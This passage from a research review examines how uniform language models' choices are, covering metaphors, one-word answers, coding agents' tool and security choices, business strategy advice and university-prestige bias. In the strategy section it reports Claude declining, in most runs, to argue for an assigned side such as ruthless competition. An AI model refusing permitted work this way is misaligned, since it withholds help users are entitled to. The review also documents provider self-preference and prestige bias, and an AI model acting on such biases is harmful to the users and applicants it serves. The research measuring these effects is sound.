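The claim about two clusters is less well supported than the general finding. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a time metaphor 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each reply compared time to. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. The shares total more than 100% because 132 replies offered several metaphors. There were 37 different comparisons in all, most of them rare. Of the replies from the original 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

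This correction makes the example a stronger case of concentration. Two equally common metaphors would give an effective number of 2. Of the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and 5.2% used the runner-up, which gives an effective number of about 1.4, or 1.9 by the entropy-based formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use. Most of the variety came from five models that tend to answer with a list of options, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a single-metaphor reply. The single-metaphor replies are the closer analogy to an agent running a shop, because it can list ten concepts in its notes but has to choose one to open.

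Replies about time are unusually likely to share a main idea, however. When Claude sorted samples of replies on 12 topics by main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the replies about time and 23% of those about nature, with an average of 39% across all 12 topics.

### People answering the same requests

The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that nearly always uses it might be imitating people faithfully. Neither study can rule this out, because neither includes human replies for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

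Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* by using an existing collection of prompts that volunteers had answered. They gave 390 of the prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 models with downloadable weights, and compared the models' answers with about three human answers per prompt.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
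| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between answers from different models and answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike, but the gap of 0.093 is far smaller than the difference between any of these figures and the 0.1 for random pairs. The models' answers were more alike in all of the 13 languages except Basque, where the people's were more alike.

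Some of the gap could reflect length or style, since the models' replies were about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues tested this for repeated answers from one model by cutting every text to 500 characters and counting shared sequences of letters instead of using embeddings. The models still repeated themselves more than people repeated one another, by almost as much as before. The researchers did not run this check on the comparison between different models. Each prompt also had only a few human answers, though the resulting error should largely average out over 390 prompts.

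Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. They found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the responses.

### Counting single words

Embeddings mix a text's content with its style. In the one-word census, Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for answers that a program can compare letter by letter. Each of the 105 models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times in separate conversations, giving about 80,000 answers.

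In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. In the median category, the top answer accounted for 58%. When models were asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were oak. The prompt "Pick a word" allowed any word, yet 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The 87 models from major labs agreed with one another at least as much as the full set did, so obscure or small models do not explain this concentration.

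Without smoothing, "serendipity" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.46, or about 1.1 bits. Orange made up 3 of 828 answers to "Name a fruit", so it scores about 8.1 bits. A model's score is the average over its answers. The table gives some examples, along with how often each model gave something other than the most common answer and how many different answers it gave, on average, in eight tries.

| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers other than the most common | Different answers in eight tries |
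|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 | 61% | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 41% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.34 | 36% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

Phi-4 had the highest score of all 105 models and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. In general, models with light post-training and models tuned to play characters scored high, while the major labs' heavily trained assistants scored low. Differences between neighboring ranks mean little, but the overall order barely changed when Parikh rescored each model without its relatives in the comparison group.

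A high score can come from scattered answers or from an unusual favorite. WizardLM-2, a model in the first group, scored 3.04 bits at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, where a model gives only its favorite, it fell to 0.94 and became the most conventional of all. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, named gouda in all eight tries when asked for a cheese. Its choice of cheese is completely concentrated and also unconventional among models. (Lowering the temperature is not a complete test, since 47 of the 105 services ignored the setting.)

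Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. Among answers to "Name an inventor" other than Edison, 95% were Tesla, and among condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian and 34% rambutan. If agents choose shops in the same way, an owner who forbids gift shops may get the second choice of most other agents.

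Agents often reason at length before they act, and Parikh could switch this reasoning off for 25 of the models. Their average surprisal was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 bits with the normal setting, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers with the normal setting. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't automatically lead a model away from the obvious choice. But the models had nothing to find out about trees or fruit, whereas an agent reasoning about a shop can consider rents and sales figures, so the effect there could be quite different.

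### Are newer models more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested models released over three years on the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and on the Alternate Uses Task, in which people or models think of new uses for an everyday object. The answers became significantly less varied over time, as measured by embedding similarity.

The census has a less regular pattern. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers. Claude models did too over their first nine releases, but several from the fifth generation then became less conventional again. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored between 1.67 and 1.98 bits, while Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35. DeepSeek's score rose from 1.61 to 3.23 with v3.2, then fell to between 1.8 and 1.9 with v4.

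Part of the apparent trend comes from the mix of small and large models in each lineage. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero. Without Claude it was −0.40, but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data. The census therefore supports a decline in particular lineages but not a general law. The decline was sharpest in categories with a dominant favorite, where the newest models from the major lineages averaged 0.48 bits of surprisal, compared with 1.04 for the oldest.

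The two studies might disagree because newer models are converging more on a common way of writing than on common choices, which would affect embeddings but not one-word answers. Neither study tests this explanation. Either way, there is little sign that developers have fixed the problem. The mostly newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.805 between repeated metaphors, in line with the 2025 results.

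### Testing the "median human"

The claim that a language model answers like the median human can only mean that it answers like a typical person, because trees and inventors have no natural order. Parikh tested this idea with category norms, which record the examples people give when psychologists name a category. These norms come from American undergraduates around 2004, and 20 of the categories match prompts in the census.

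The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the students'. The exceptions were occupations, where the difference was one percentage point, and countries, where most students named their own.

The models also almost never gave some of the students' second most common answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. It would have appeared more than a hundred times if the models' answers had the same distribution as the students'. Tomato was the first vegetable named by 11% of students but made up 0.2% of the models' answers, possibly because it is botanically a fruit.

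Repeated answers from the same models could exaggerate the difference, so Parikh also gave each model one vote. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the models' answers were still less varied, with an effective number of answers of 2.2, compared with 8.9 for students. The models cast 92% of their votes for answers that at least one student also gave, but their top answer usually differed from the students'.

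The models' top answer was the category's most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so frequency alone does not explain their choices. "Serendipity", for example, is an uncommon word but a stock example of a lovely one. The models may favor words that writers use as examples of a category, or words that people admire, more than words that people use often. The census does not distinguish between these explanations.

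Models also differ in how much they converge. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compares the words that people and models give in response to a cue. For "beach", people gave 30 different responses, a Mistral model gave 17, a Llama model gave 4 and a Qwen model gave only 1.

The comparison with students is inexact because each student listed several examples and because answers depend on the exact wording of the prompt. When asked to "Name a gemstone", models answered diamond 30% of the time and sapphire 27%, but when asked for "a precious stone", they answered diamond 88% of the time. Parikh therefore repeated six categories with 44 models, using the original wording. A default can evidently depend on a phrase that the person giving the instruction considers unimportant.

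The comparison is also between groups of models and groups of people. One person asked to name a tree on eight different days might say oak every time, so a model that repeats its answer is not necessarily more predictable than an individual. But thousands of shop owners can use the same model, whereas human founders each bring their own habits to a single shop.

### From naming a tree to choosing a shop

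One-word answers are good evidence that models from different companies share defaults when nothing in the request favors one answer. They also allow an exact comparison with people, which is rare in this field. But they cannot show whether defaulting makes answers worse, because oak answers "Name a tree" exactly as well as elm does, and every valid answer has a regret of zero. The census also does not test the effect of breadth, because it has no guided version of the request to compare with the open one.

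When a decision has consequences, facts can also outweigh a default, as they did in Hou and Tang's puzzles. A model that outputs "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree might therefore still choose a shop sensibly if it gathers the relevant facts. Without those facts, it may fall back on a default shop, as it does with trees.

The census is probably most informative about the many small decisions that agents make without research, such as what to call the shop or which color to paint the door. Most of these have several equally good answers, so a conventional choice is harmless by itself, but it can become a problem when other agents make the same one. A shop's name is less useful if three competitors' agents have picked it too, and an agent that considers only its own shop has no reason to check for this.

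## What coding agents pick when nobody names a tool

Software projects offer a cleaner record than most other settings of what agents decide when an instruction leaves the choice open. A researcher can restore a project to its starting state in seconds, give a coding agent the same open request repeatedly, and see what it chose each time from the files it changed. When a developer writes only "add a database", the agent picks a product, installs it and writes code that depends on it. Automated tests can then check whether two different choices both work.

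### The tools Claude Code installs

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent in four newly started projects, including a project-management website and a data-processing service. They wrote 100 requests in 20 categories, such as payments and databases, without naming a tool. One request was "how do i deploy this?" They ran the requests that suited each project three times on each of three Claude models, and reset the project after every request. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear main pick.

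In some categories, agents picked one product almost every time. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases a program automatically when its code changes, accounted for 94% of picks in its category, and Stripe accounted for 91% in payments. The effective number of options was about 1.1 in GitHub Actions' category and 2.4 in databases, where PostgreSQL led with 58%. When a model received the same request three times, it made the same pick each time in 73% of cases. Rephrasing a request changed the top tool in about a quarter of cases.

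Yet the agent's most common single choice was to write the feature itself, which it did in 252 responses, or 12% of the total. It did so in 69% of its picks for feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off for particular users, although several companies sell this as a service. The overall count makes custom code look somewhat more popular than it is, because it combines picks from 12 categories, while GitHub Actions can be picked in only one. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these responses by hand and found that about 80% were clear cases of building from scratch.

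In 136 responses, the agent did not choose a tool but asked a clarifying question, such as how many background jobs the program would have to handle.

These results are good evidence of concentration, but they don't show that the agent chooses what developers typically choose, because no developers answered the same requests. Some picks suggest that the agent doesn't simply follow the market. Redux, a well-known library for managing the data behind a web page, was never its first choice. The newest model also favored newer tools. Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, released in 2019, in 79% of its picks for connecting the website to its database, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, released in 2022, every time. Such tools may be fashionable rather than typical. Ong and Vikati say they cannot tell whether a tool wins because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

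Ong and Vikati publish these studies as Amplifying, a company that helps makers of developer tools measure and improve how coding agents find and use their products. The company benefits if toolmakers believe that agents' picks matter a great deal. This is a reason to be cautious about its claims that agents decide which products survive, but less of a reason to doubt its counts. A separate problem with the February counts is that Claude Code extracted the picks from its own responses.

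### Why agents write their own code

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 12 categories and five projects. The two agents had the same top pick in 7 of the 12 categories. In six of those, the pick was custom code, which is weaker evidence of convergence between companies than a shared product would be, because two agents that each write their own search tool or login check may write very different ones. The only product that came first for both was Grafana, which developers use to collect and inspect a program's logs.

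Custom code has since become more common. In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the February requests with Claude Fable 5, and custom code made up 21.4% of its 761 picks. The share was 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 20.5% for Opus 4.8, whose training data end at the same time as Fable's. The change was largest for caching, which means storing recent results in memory so a program doesn't have to recompute them. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable did in 57% of its caching picks.

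Whether writing a custom cache is unconventional depends on how often developers do so in new projects, which Amplifying did not measure. Fable's replies gave reasons that fit the project. In one, it wrote that a small in-memory cache suits a single-process program, and that the developer could switch to Redis, the standard product, once the program needed more. In about a third of its custom builds, Fable named a product as a later replacement.

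Another reply points to a cause unrelated to training data. Fable built a login system itself because Supabase, the service it would have used, requires an account that only a person can open. So what looks like a preference may partly come from limits on what the agent can do. The developer could open that account in a few minutes, and the service might be the better choice for her.

Fable's top pick also changed with the type of project in 13 of the 20 categories. It put the project-management website on the hosting service Vercel every time, but most often chose Docker for the data-processing service. Some of these changes were unavoidable, since a tool for testing Python code is no use in a JavaScript project. In other categories, such as file storage, the agent had a choice.

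### Popular tools that fit poorly

A default does harm only if another option would have been better. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, looked for such cases in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models wrote code in a single reply rather than working as agents.

The first test used 525 Python tasks that came with reference solutions. For 305 of them, the reference solution did not use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but in 192 of those tasks at least one model response did. The researchers had instructed the models to use an external library, which could have encouraged this, but they found similar preferences when they relaxed the instruction. The NumPy solutions are not necessarily worse than the references, because NumPy may make the code shorter, although it has to be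 installed and kept up to date.

The second, more telling test used five projects for which programmers usually consider Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Twist and colleagues asked each of eight models 100 times per project to write the initial code. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations (58%). For the trading platform, five of the eight models used it in all 100 responses. No model used Rust, a language known for speed and safe memory handling, for any project.

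The models could often name a better option than the one they used. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank languages for the same projects, their top recommendation matched their most-used language in only 7 of the 40 cases. Hou and Tang found a similar gap with their puzzles. This suggests that an agent's written plan may not reliably predict the code it writes, though current agents might follow their plans more closely.

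Agents working in real projects use a much wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that five coding agents made to public software projects. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries, whereas each model in the earlier study used fewer than 40 across hundreds of tasks. Twist and Zhang suggest that the surrounding project encourages this variety. But the pull requests came from 1,832 projects that already used different libraries, and only 1.3% of them added a new library. The agents may mostly have used the libraries each project already had, which would explain the variety without showing that agents choose widely when the decision is theirs.

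### Favoring the provider's own products

Many companies that train models also sell cloud services, and their models might favor those services for reasons other than popularity. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this with 20 programming tasks, such as storing files or converting speech to text, for which several companies offer comparable services. They measured how often a model chose services from its own provider's group, then subtracted how often three models with no ties to any of the providers chose them. The subtraction accounts for popularity, since models would often choose a popular service even if none favored its own provider.

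Six of the ten models with such ties clearly preferred their own side when they wrote code in a single reply. The largest difference was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the same model worked as an agent and built a ten-file project, the difference rose to 39.2 points. Showing the models a list of documented alternatives did not consistently remove the preference, so failure to think of other options does not fully explain it.

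Early choices also carried over to later files. In projects where Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services averaged about a 90% share in four later files, even though those files did unrelated jobs. Some of this could reflect a plan for the whole project. But when Catal and colleagues supplied a first file that used a particular provider, the three models they tested largely used the same provider in later files.

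Amplifying found similar gaps between Codex and Claude Code. Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, made up 27% of Codex's picks for feature flags and none of Claude Code's. Bun, which Anthropic had bought, made up 63% of Claude Code's picks for running JavaScript and 13% of Codex's. Amplifying notes that differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern.

Other findings better fit the explanation that models choose popular tools. In *The Invisible Hand* (2025), more than 78.7% of the speech-recognition programs that seven models wrote used Google's services. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) found that the two Chinese models mostly agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 when asked in English. Kimi K3 most often recommended Claude, a competitor's product, for adding a language model to a program. The answers changed when they asked the same questions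 in Chinese.

A shared preference for popular products promotes monoculture by making agents from different companies choose alike, while a preference for the provider's own products makes their choices differ. Either preference can concentrate a single agent's choices on one product, so finding that concentration in one company's agent doesn't show which preference is the cause.

### When the project already contains an answer

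In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly agents hold to their defaults. They built a small task-management program in Python with six endpoints, three for tasks and three for projects. An endpoint is an address where a program answers a particular kind of request. Each agent had to add a seventh endpoint that returned a single task. The researchers studied six decisions, each with two options that passed the same hidden tests.

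| Decision | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Format of a task's ID | Number | Text |
| Name of a field | project_id | projectId |
| Layout of the reply | Plain | Inside an outer "data" field |
| Name of a yes/no field | completed | is_completed |
| Missing task | Return an error directly | Pass the error to a central handler |
| Choice of priority label | Lookup table | Series of if-statements |

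The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. Zhu and colleagues first removed all six endpoints so the agents had nothing to copy, then ran each agent 15 times on each decision. All four agents had the same default in every pair, and 359 of the 360 runs followed it. The researchers observe that each default is the most direct way to write the code in Python, which could explain the agreement without assuming that the agents favor fashionable choices.

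They then put the endpoints back, with all six rewritten to use the option the agents had not chosen. This time, 359 of 360 runs followed the existing code. Use of the lookup table, for example, fell from 59 of 60 runs to none.

This result may be partly due to the instructions, because the task in this second stage told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. Zhu and colleagues also tested agents without guidance on the choice, using four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, all 945 classifiable working solutions followed the existing code for the same kind of data. For the layout of the reply, 355 of 417 did. One exception was Sonnet 4.6, which kept its plain layout in all 30 runs in the Go project although the nearby code used the outer field.

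The influence of existing code depended heavily on where it was. The agents adopted the alternative in 21% of runs when one of the three task endpoints used it, 49% when two did and 96% when all three did. They adopted it in only 4% of runs when all three project endpoints used it and the task endpoints did not. With two examples of text IDs in the task files, GPT-6 Sol adopted text IDs in none of 15 runs, but it did so in all 15 when the researchers moved the examples to different task files.

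Explicit instructions could reverse the effect again. In a smaller experiment where all existing code pointed to one option, agents switched to the other in 59 of 60 runs when a written rule gave it priority. They switched in 38 runs when given a code example without such a rule, and in none without guidance. Supplying such context is an obvious remedy for unwanted defaults, at least if someone knows what to ask for.

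This is close to a direct test of whether the breadth of a mandate matters. The new endpoint must do the same thing in both conditions, but in one the agent has to decide how to write it, while in the other the project has in effect already decided. The results show that a nearly universal default can disappear once the project settles the choice. Defaults measured in empty projects may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do in an established one.

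The agents remained conventional when given precedent, but they followed the project's convention instead of the one the models share. Within each condition, almost every run made the same choice, so the choices were just as concentrated with precedent as without it. Following the project's convention is usually sensible for an agent that extends someone else's code, because consistent code is easier to maintain.

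The precedent also gives the agent an answer rather than a better way to find one, so it works more like "Open a bookshop" than like an instruction to compare the profits of several shops. Because both options pass the same tests, choosing the wrong one does almost no harm, so the experiment cannot show that a broad mandate leads to worse choices. A more revealing experiment would fill a project with slow or insecure code and check whether agents copy it. Zhu and colleagues also left only one decision open at a time, while "build a web app" leaves open dozens that depend on one another.

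### Was the default worse?

Conventional choices have advantages in software. A popular library usually has good documentation, regular security fixes and many people who know how to use it, including whoever maintains the program after the agent has finished. Twist and colleagues add that well-established libraries often lead to code that runs reliably. An obscure library that is slightly faster could easily take more work over several years. In the terms used earlier, low surprisal may often go with low regret in software.

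Most of these studies did not measure quality. Amplifying surveyed which tools agents picked but did not build the same program with the alternatives. Catal and colleagues say their results do not show that the favored services are inferior, and they did not measure later costs. Twist and colleagues came closer by choosing projects poorly suited to Python, but they relied on general knowledge about the language and did not run the programs to compare their speed.

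The exception is *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), which tested the finished code. In 12 sessions, Claude Code and Codex built the same web application from requests that specified its features but left most security decisions open. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 automated tests, 25 for stated requirements and 8 for protections that nobody had asked for.

To protect stored passwords, Claude Code installed bcrypt, a widely used library, in all six of its sessions, while Codex always used functions built into the programming language or its runtime. Ong and Vikati consider both acceptable. For login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, Codex wrote its own code in two of its six sessions. The Python version compared signatures in a way that is open to attack in theory and did not check which algorithm a token claimed to use. An established library,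 the conventional choice, would probably have been safer.

The clearest shortcoming was that neither agent limited repeated login attempts or added the standard security headers, which tell a browser to block certain attacks, in any of the 12 sessions. Only three sessions produced a program that rejected weak passwords. If many agents leave the same gaps, one attack could work against many programs. But Ong and Vikati did not repeat the sessions with a general instruction to make the application secure, so it is unclear whether the breadth of the requests caused the omissions. They also did not give the task to human developers, who might have left the same gaps.

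The biggest difference in quality came from the framework, the ready-made foundation on which a program is built. Ong and Vikati chose it for the agents, setting up the application in either FastAPI or Next.js. On the stated requirements, the agents scored 92 to 96% with FastAPI and averaged 73 to 75% with Next.js. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. An agent told only to build a web application would also have to choose the framework, and a poor default there could matter more than its choice of password library.

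## How models choose strategies and people

Researchers can't check a strategy or hiring decision as quickly as they can test a coding agent's program, because a company follows one strategy at a time and an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Most studies of these decisions therefore change one detail of a case and record whether the model's answer changes. This shows what a model responds to, but usually not whether the response was a mistake.

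### Seven business dilemmas

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked seven leading models to choose between two sides of common business dilemmas. According to Rogelberg's *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026), the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the study included 15,000 simulations. On six of the seven dilemmas, nearly all the models favored the same side.

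| Dilemma | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| Distinctive products or low prices | Distinctive products |
| Use AI to assist workers or to replace them | Assist them |
| Long-term or short-term results | Long-term |
| Central or local decisions | Local |
| Collaborate or compete with rivals | Collaborate (DeepSeek chose to compete) |
| Gradual or radical innovation | Gradual |
| Explore new business or exploit the existing one | No shared preference |

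The preferences for local decisions, collaboration and gradual innovation are less certain than the others because they come from *The Wrong Question*, The Profit Elevator newsletter's summary of the article.

University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* varied both the company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the instructions, from an open question to a request for pros and cons. The advice mostly stayed the same, and even detailed descriptions of the company weakened the models' preferences only modestly. Swapping the order of the two options changed some answers but not the overall pattern. An answer that depends on the order of the options shows little preference for either, so the models' views on some of these dilemmas may be weaker than the table suggests.

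When the models did not have to choose between two strategies, they often recommended both. Romasanta and colleagues warn against such hybrid strategies because they lack focus. An agent with an open-ended mandate does not have to choose between low prices and distinctive products either, so it could split a small budget evenly between them and do neither well.

Romasanta and colleagues call this kind of advice "trendslop" and trace it to the training data, where words like "augmentation" have good associations and "commoditization" has bad ones. That explanation fits most of the choices in the table, but it fits the preference for gradual innovation less well, because business writing also often praises disruption. Caution may explain that preference better.

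A small replication had a different result for context. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the dilemmas. GPT-4o favored the fashionable side when the question was generic, but specific details about the organization reversed its recommendation. It gave a direct recommendation in 98% of runs with those details, compared with 72% without them. Claude responded to context about as much, but when told to argue for a particular side, it failed to comply in 75% of runs, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o. This gap was widest when the models were told to argue for ruthless competition.

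The replication had only about 40 runs per model and type of prompt, too few to overturn the larger study. The two studies may also have used different kinds of context. A company description that clearly favors one strategy should change more answers than one that gives only the company's size and industry.

### Was the advice wrong?

According to Rogelberg, the researchers reasoned that advice based on each company's situation would vary, so they took uniform advice as a sign of bias. But they compared the models' answers with one another, not with the results of following either strategy. Uniform advice is a mistake only if the best strategy differs between companies and the description reveals which one a company needs.

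Suppose, for illustration, that distinctive products are the better strategy for 70% of companies and low prices are better for the other 30%. An adviser that always recommends distinctive products is right 70% of the time. One that recommends low prices to a random 30% of companies gives more varied advice but is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Now suppose the company's description points to the right strategy 65% of the time. When it points to low prices, the chance that low prices really are better is

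(0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) ≈ 44%

Distinctive products are still the better bet, so a perfect adviser would recommend them to every company. If the description were right 80% of the time, the chance would rise to 63%, and the adviser should change its answer. Ignoring the description would then lower the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 70%.

Knowing only that a company is a "start-up" or a "conglomerate" probably doesn't help much in deciding whether it should compete on price, so a model may be right to ignore the label. Detailed descriptions should matter more, so their modest effect is the most worrying result. But showing that the advice was wrong would require knowing which strategies those descriptions supported.

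Fashionable advice also isn't necessarily what most companies follow. Many firms compete on price, and The Profit Elevator observes that advice like this would never have produced Walmart. Romasanta and colleagues did not count how many firms choose each side, so their results can't be used to calculate the surprisal of a recommendation relative to what real companies do. The results are evidence that models' recommendations are concentrated, and perhaps that models prefer what managers admire. Such a preference would resemble the shift toward an ideal that researchers have found when models sample answers to other questions.

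The one comparison with managers concerns how they approach decisions, not which strategies they choose. Powerful Problem Solving's *Don't let your LLM drive* compared 13 models with 1,600 executives who had at least 15 years of professional experience, using a self-assessment of the kinds of questions they ask. Each model took it 200 times. The models' mix of questions differed markedly from the executives', which counts against the idea that a model simply behaves like a typical manager.

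Researchers can also score strategic judgment by its accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people evaluated start-ups and predicted which of two options would be more successful. Using a language model changed how they thought about the problem and gave them more information than they could handle, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of their predictions. Because the models advised people rather than deciding alone, the result is only weak evidence about agents. A similar design could test agents by having a model choose between ventures whose results are already known but are not in its training data.

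Good advice, like a shop name, may lose value when every competitor gets it, especially if the advice is specific. Ten shops told to "offer something distinctive" could still sell ten different products, but "open a gift shop" could put ten gift shops on one street. The strategy study measured agreement only at the general level, so it doesn't show whether the models would also recommend the same products.

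### Files that differ only in the university

An agent that runs a shop also has to choose people, and choosing someone with a credential, such as a degree from a well-known university, is easy to defend. Researchers use audits to measure how much a credential counts. They take one application, change only the name of the university, and have a model score each version. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the name. A factorial audit varies two or more details in every combination, so researchers can separate their effects.

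*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) used this design to separate the effect of a university's prestige from the effect of its country. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, such as research jobs and business loans. The table shows the average scores.

| | United States | Latin America |
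|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.76 | UNAM, Mexico: 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

The effect of prestige is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 0.185 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28). The effect of country, calculated from the columns, is 0.126 points (0.04 to 0.22). Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters more, although country had a slightly larger effect in the hiring scenarios.

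Most of both effects comes from MIT. The other three universities are within 0.08 points of one another, and the difference between UNAM and Framingham State is too small to distinguish from zero. The same pattern appears in another of their experiments, where MIT led the University of Guayaquil by 0.30 points and about two-thirds of that gap lay between MIT and the next university, the Universidad de Chile. Because each cell has only one university, these results could reflect a bonus for one very famous name more than a general sensitivity to rank.

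The gaps are also small. If models give whole-number scores, an average gap of 0.3 points could mean that three files in ten score one point higher. That would rarely lift a weak candidate above a strong one, but it could decide between two who are otherwise tied. An agent that uses the same model for every vacancy would break those ties in the same direction.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, using peer review. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge ten papers from the journal *PNAS* as if they were new submissions. They first disguised the papers, because the model could name who really wrote six of them, then attributed them to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states. They collected 402,500 responses.

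The model gave quality scores that were 1.0% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer when the author was at a less prestigious university. The share of reviews that recommended rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference. The drop in editor scores was more reliable and appeared in all three fields, ranging from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences.

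Naming an author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous papers, a larger effect than that of the author's university. By these estimates, even papers from the less prestigious universities were rejected less often than anonymous ones. Prestige alone therefore doesn't explain the headline result that revealing identities cuts rejections by a quarter.

All ten papers had passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers. They also tested only one small model, which is now old.

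No human reviewers judged the same papers, so the study can't show whether prestige influences the model more or less than it influences people. Prestige does influence people, and Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

### When a credential is useful evidence

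Whether it is a mistake to favor a credential depends on what else is in the file. Suppose an agent needs a bookkeeper, and 40% of applicants can do the job well. Of those who can, 30% went to a famous university, compared with 10% of those who can't. (These figures are invented too.)

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that an applicant is good by the ratio of those shares. The odds start at 2 to 3. For an applicant from a famous university, the ratio is 3 (30% divided by 10%), which raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. For an applicant from any other university, the ratio is 7/9 (70% divided by 90%), which lowers the chance to 34%. If the agent knows nothing else, it should prefer the applicant from the famous university.

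Now suppose every file includes the result of a test in which applicants balance a month of accounts. Whichever university they attended, 95% of the good bookkeepers pass and 5% of the others do. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that an applicant is a good bookkeeper by 19.

| What the file shows | Famous university | Other university | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University only | 66.7% | 34.1% | 32.6 points |
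| University and a passed test | 97.4% | 90.8% | 6.6 points |
| University and certain proof of skill | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The university is the same evidence in every row, but it matters less when the file already shows the skill. An agent that added about 33 points for a famous university in every case would be wrong, because it would weigh the credential as if there were no test result. It would also be wrong to pay much more for the famous university's graduate if both candidates have passed the test.

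This suggests a way to test a model without knowing who the best candidate is, because the gap between universities should shrink as the other evidence gets stronger. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache report an experiment that combined two universities with two journals. Among candidates who had published in a little-known journal, which Leyva-Vázquez edits, those from MIT scored 0.53 points higher than those from Guayaquil. Among candidates who had published in *Nature*, the gap was 0.15. A smaller gap is consistent with Bayes' rule, but the candidates with *Nature* papers already scored about 8 out of 10, which may have left less room for a gap.

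The journal added 1.94 points, far more than the university did. A journal name is also a credential, and the models could not read the paper. But *Nature* selects individual papers, so publication there is better evidence about a candidate's own work than a university affiliation is. Some of the journal's effect therefore probably reflects sound reasoning.

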